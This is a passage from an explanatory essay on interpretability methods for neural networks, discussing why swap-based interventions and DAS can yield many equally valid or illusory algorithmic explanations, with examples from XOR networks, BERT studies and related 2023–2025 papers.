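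Some of these differences may be trivial. We can compute "exclusive or" as "at least one, and not both", or as "not (both or neither)". A unit that stores "at least one" also stores "neither" if we reverse the labels "true" and "false", so every interchange intervention gives the same result under both descriptions.

In another network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas for "exclusive or"; 52 failed the swap test and four passed. Two of the four are the descriptions above. The other two only add an unnecessary step, such as checking again that at least one input is true. All four are basically the same algorithm, so this is quite a good result for the test.

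Other ambiguities are more serious. Méloux and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, which starts with part of the network and then looks for logical operations that match its units. One unit's activation fell as more inputs became true, and they could divide its values into high and low at two different points:

| True inputs | Activation | Divided at −0.003 | Divided at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
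| None | above 0.321 | high | high |
| One | between the two | high | low |
| Both | below −0.003 | low | low |
| "High" means | | not both | neither |

The unit computes "not both" if we divide its values at the lower point and "neither" if we divide them at the higher one. Each reading can be part of a correct explanation of the network's answers. This approach doesn't use swaps, and it found far more explanations than the swap test did, with 45,543 in the main example.

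Larger networks had more explanations. As Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of perfect matches in the swap test rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of their networks had exactly one. But the number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several logical functions at once, at least up to four functions. More demanding tasks may therefore allow fewer alternative explanations.

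The tasks in the early studies were much more demanding than "exclusive or", which has only four inputs if random noise is ignored. That gives 16 ordered pairs of base and source, compared with a million or more in the BERT studies. The BERT studies still did not rule out other algorithms, such as the rival hypotheses on MQNLI or one in which the MoNLI vector held separate words instead of their relation.

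Méloux and colleagues discussed whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who wants to predict or control a network may accept any explanation that works. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This is a reasonable reply if the goal is control, but it doesn't help much with the Stanford group's question of whether a network reaches its answers by one particular algorithm.

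If we want a single explanation, choosing the simplest isn't enough, because several can be equally simple. Méloux and colleagues suggested adding further requirements, for instance that an explanation also account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

### Directions that are normally idle

A swap can also change the answer through a part of the network that normally has no effect on it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this can happen when researchers swap only one direction within a vector.

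Suppose a vector has two numbers. The first differs between inputs, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second could change the answer, but it is zero for every input. So neither number helps explain the network's normal answers. Now suppose the source vector is (1, 0), the base vector is (−1, 0), and we swap the diagonal direction, which points equally along both axes. To match the source's position on the diagonal, we add 1 to both of the base's numbers.

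| What we swap | Resulting vector | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | no |
| Diagonal direction | (0, 1) | yes |
| Whole vector | (1, 0) | no |

The diagonal swap gives the second number a value it never has on real inputs. The experimenter may conclude that the network stores a variable along the diagonal, when in fact the swap has activated an idle direction. Swapping the whole vector correctly shows that this location doesn't affect the answer.

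DAS could easily select such a direction, because it searches for any direction that changes the answer in the right way. Makelov and colleagues used it on sentences with two names, like the one about Juana and Kristi. In a feed-forward layer, DAS found a direction that seemed to store the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes very little to the task. They found similar directions when they studied how a model recalls facts.

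The problem is especially likely in the middle of a feed-forward layer, because many directions there have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues considered it less likely in the vectors that pass from one layer to the next. They found a direction in those vectors that also carried the position of the names, and further experiments confirmed that the model used it. The 2023 study of MoNLI used DAS to search the same kind of vector.

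In 2024, Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied to Makelov's paper, whose published version Geiger also co-authored. According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu's group argued that the illusion may come from particular ways of evaluating a direction and that it depends on how we define causality. Méloux and colleagues report that the group also argued that researchers can still use the directions from DAS to predict and control a model's behaviour. The argument about control is fair, but it doesn't show that the model uses those directions when nobody intervenes.

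Whole-vector swaps avoid the simple version of this problem, but they can still run into it because the vector above one token is only part of a layer. Suppose the vectors above two tokens always contain the same value, and a later unit computes the difference between them. The difference is normally zero, so the unit is inactive. Swapping only one of the vectors activates the unit, which may change the answer.

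Such accidents are unlikely to explain the large cliques in the early studies. The changes would have to match the algorithm's predictions over thousands of swaps, and the researchers had only dozens of locations to choose from, whereas DAS searches a continuous range of directions.

Idle components can also make a swap fail. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that some parts of a language model become active only when another part is disabled, and then compensate for it. A swap at an important location may therefore have little effect, so a failed swap doesn't prove that the location is unimportant.

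### States the network never enters

The diagonal swap created a vector that the network never produces by itself, and this seems to be common. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) compares altered vectors with natural ones for three popular methods: moving a vector along the average difference between two groups, using sparse autoencoders, and DAS. For all three, the difference between altered and natural vectors was larger than the difference between two sets of natural vectors. This happened even with methods that are very good at producing the predicted answers, so a high success rate doesn't guarantee that the network is in a normal state.

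A whole-vector swap inserts a vector that the network produces on the source input, but the network may never produce it together with the vectors around it. In the hand-built adding network that returns *h1* + *h3*, for example, swapping *h1* with (1, 2, 3) as base and (4, 5, 6) as source leaves the hidden units at 9, 6 and 3. No input can produce these values together, because *h2* always equals *h1* + *h3* in a normal run. The mismatch is harmless here because the network doesn't use *h2*.

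An effect is harder to rule out in BERT. If we replace the vector above "elm" in layer 3 with the one above "dog", the vectors above other tokens may already contain information about "elm". The later layers then receive conflicting information, which could make a swap fail even if the vector does carry the word relation. Such a conflict is less likely to produce a large clique in which every answer matches the prediction.

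### What it means to implement an algorithm

Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation. On this view, we explain an event by identifying what made a difference to it and what would have happened if things had been different. The explanation should also give us some control over the event, at least in principle. It is computational when we use a computational model, such as a logic circuit, to pick out the relevant causes. The paper leaves the definition of "algorithm" open and allows descriptions at different levels of detail.

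If we accept this view, successful swaps are direct evidence, because each one shows what would happen if something were different. For the largest clique on MQNLI, which has 383 examples, the high-level model correctly predicts the outcome of all 146,689 swaps. It therefore explains BERT's behaviour on those examples, even if we don't know how the vector stores the information.

The adding network that only copies *x*, *y* and *z* until its final step is a harder case, because it passes every swap test for *x* + *y*. Someone who accepts less detailed descriptions can say that it implements the algorithm with *x* + *y* as an intermediate result, but someone who expects the network to compute that sum before the final step will disagree.

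Méloux and colleagues describe a condition that checks the intermediate values as well as the final answer. It requires a translation from the network's activations to the values of the algorithm's variables that is correct at each step. This still doesn't exclude the copying network, because the translation can turn the copies 4 and 5 into "9", and so do the addition that the network hasn't done yet.

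Constructive abstraction, the relation behind the 2021 proof, also allows any translation from a location's vectors to a variable's values. The early studies had no learned map that could alter the vectors, but their definition leaves some of the same freedom in interpreting them. I expect any stricter definition would need to limit how much of the computation this translation may do.

Philosophers discussed a similar problem long before these experiments. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of abstract machine, if we can match their states however we like. Sutter and colleagues' theorem leads to much the same conclusion for neural networks and reversible maps.

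Another criticism, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to a 2024 paper by Aaron Mueller, is that "what if" questions can miss some causes. This could happen if BERT stored copies of a relation above several words. Mueller also argued that causal dependence in a network doesn't always carry over from one step to the next. On MQNLI, for example, the relation between the object nouns could affect the relation between the larger phrases, which could affect the answer, without the nouns' relation affecting the answer.
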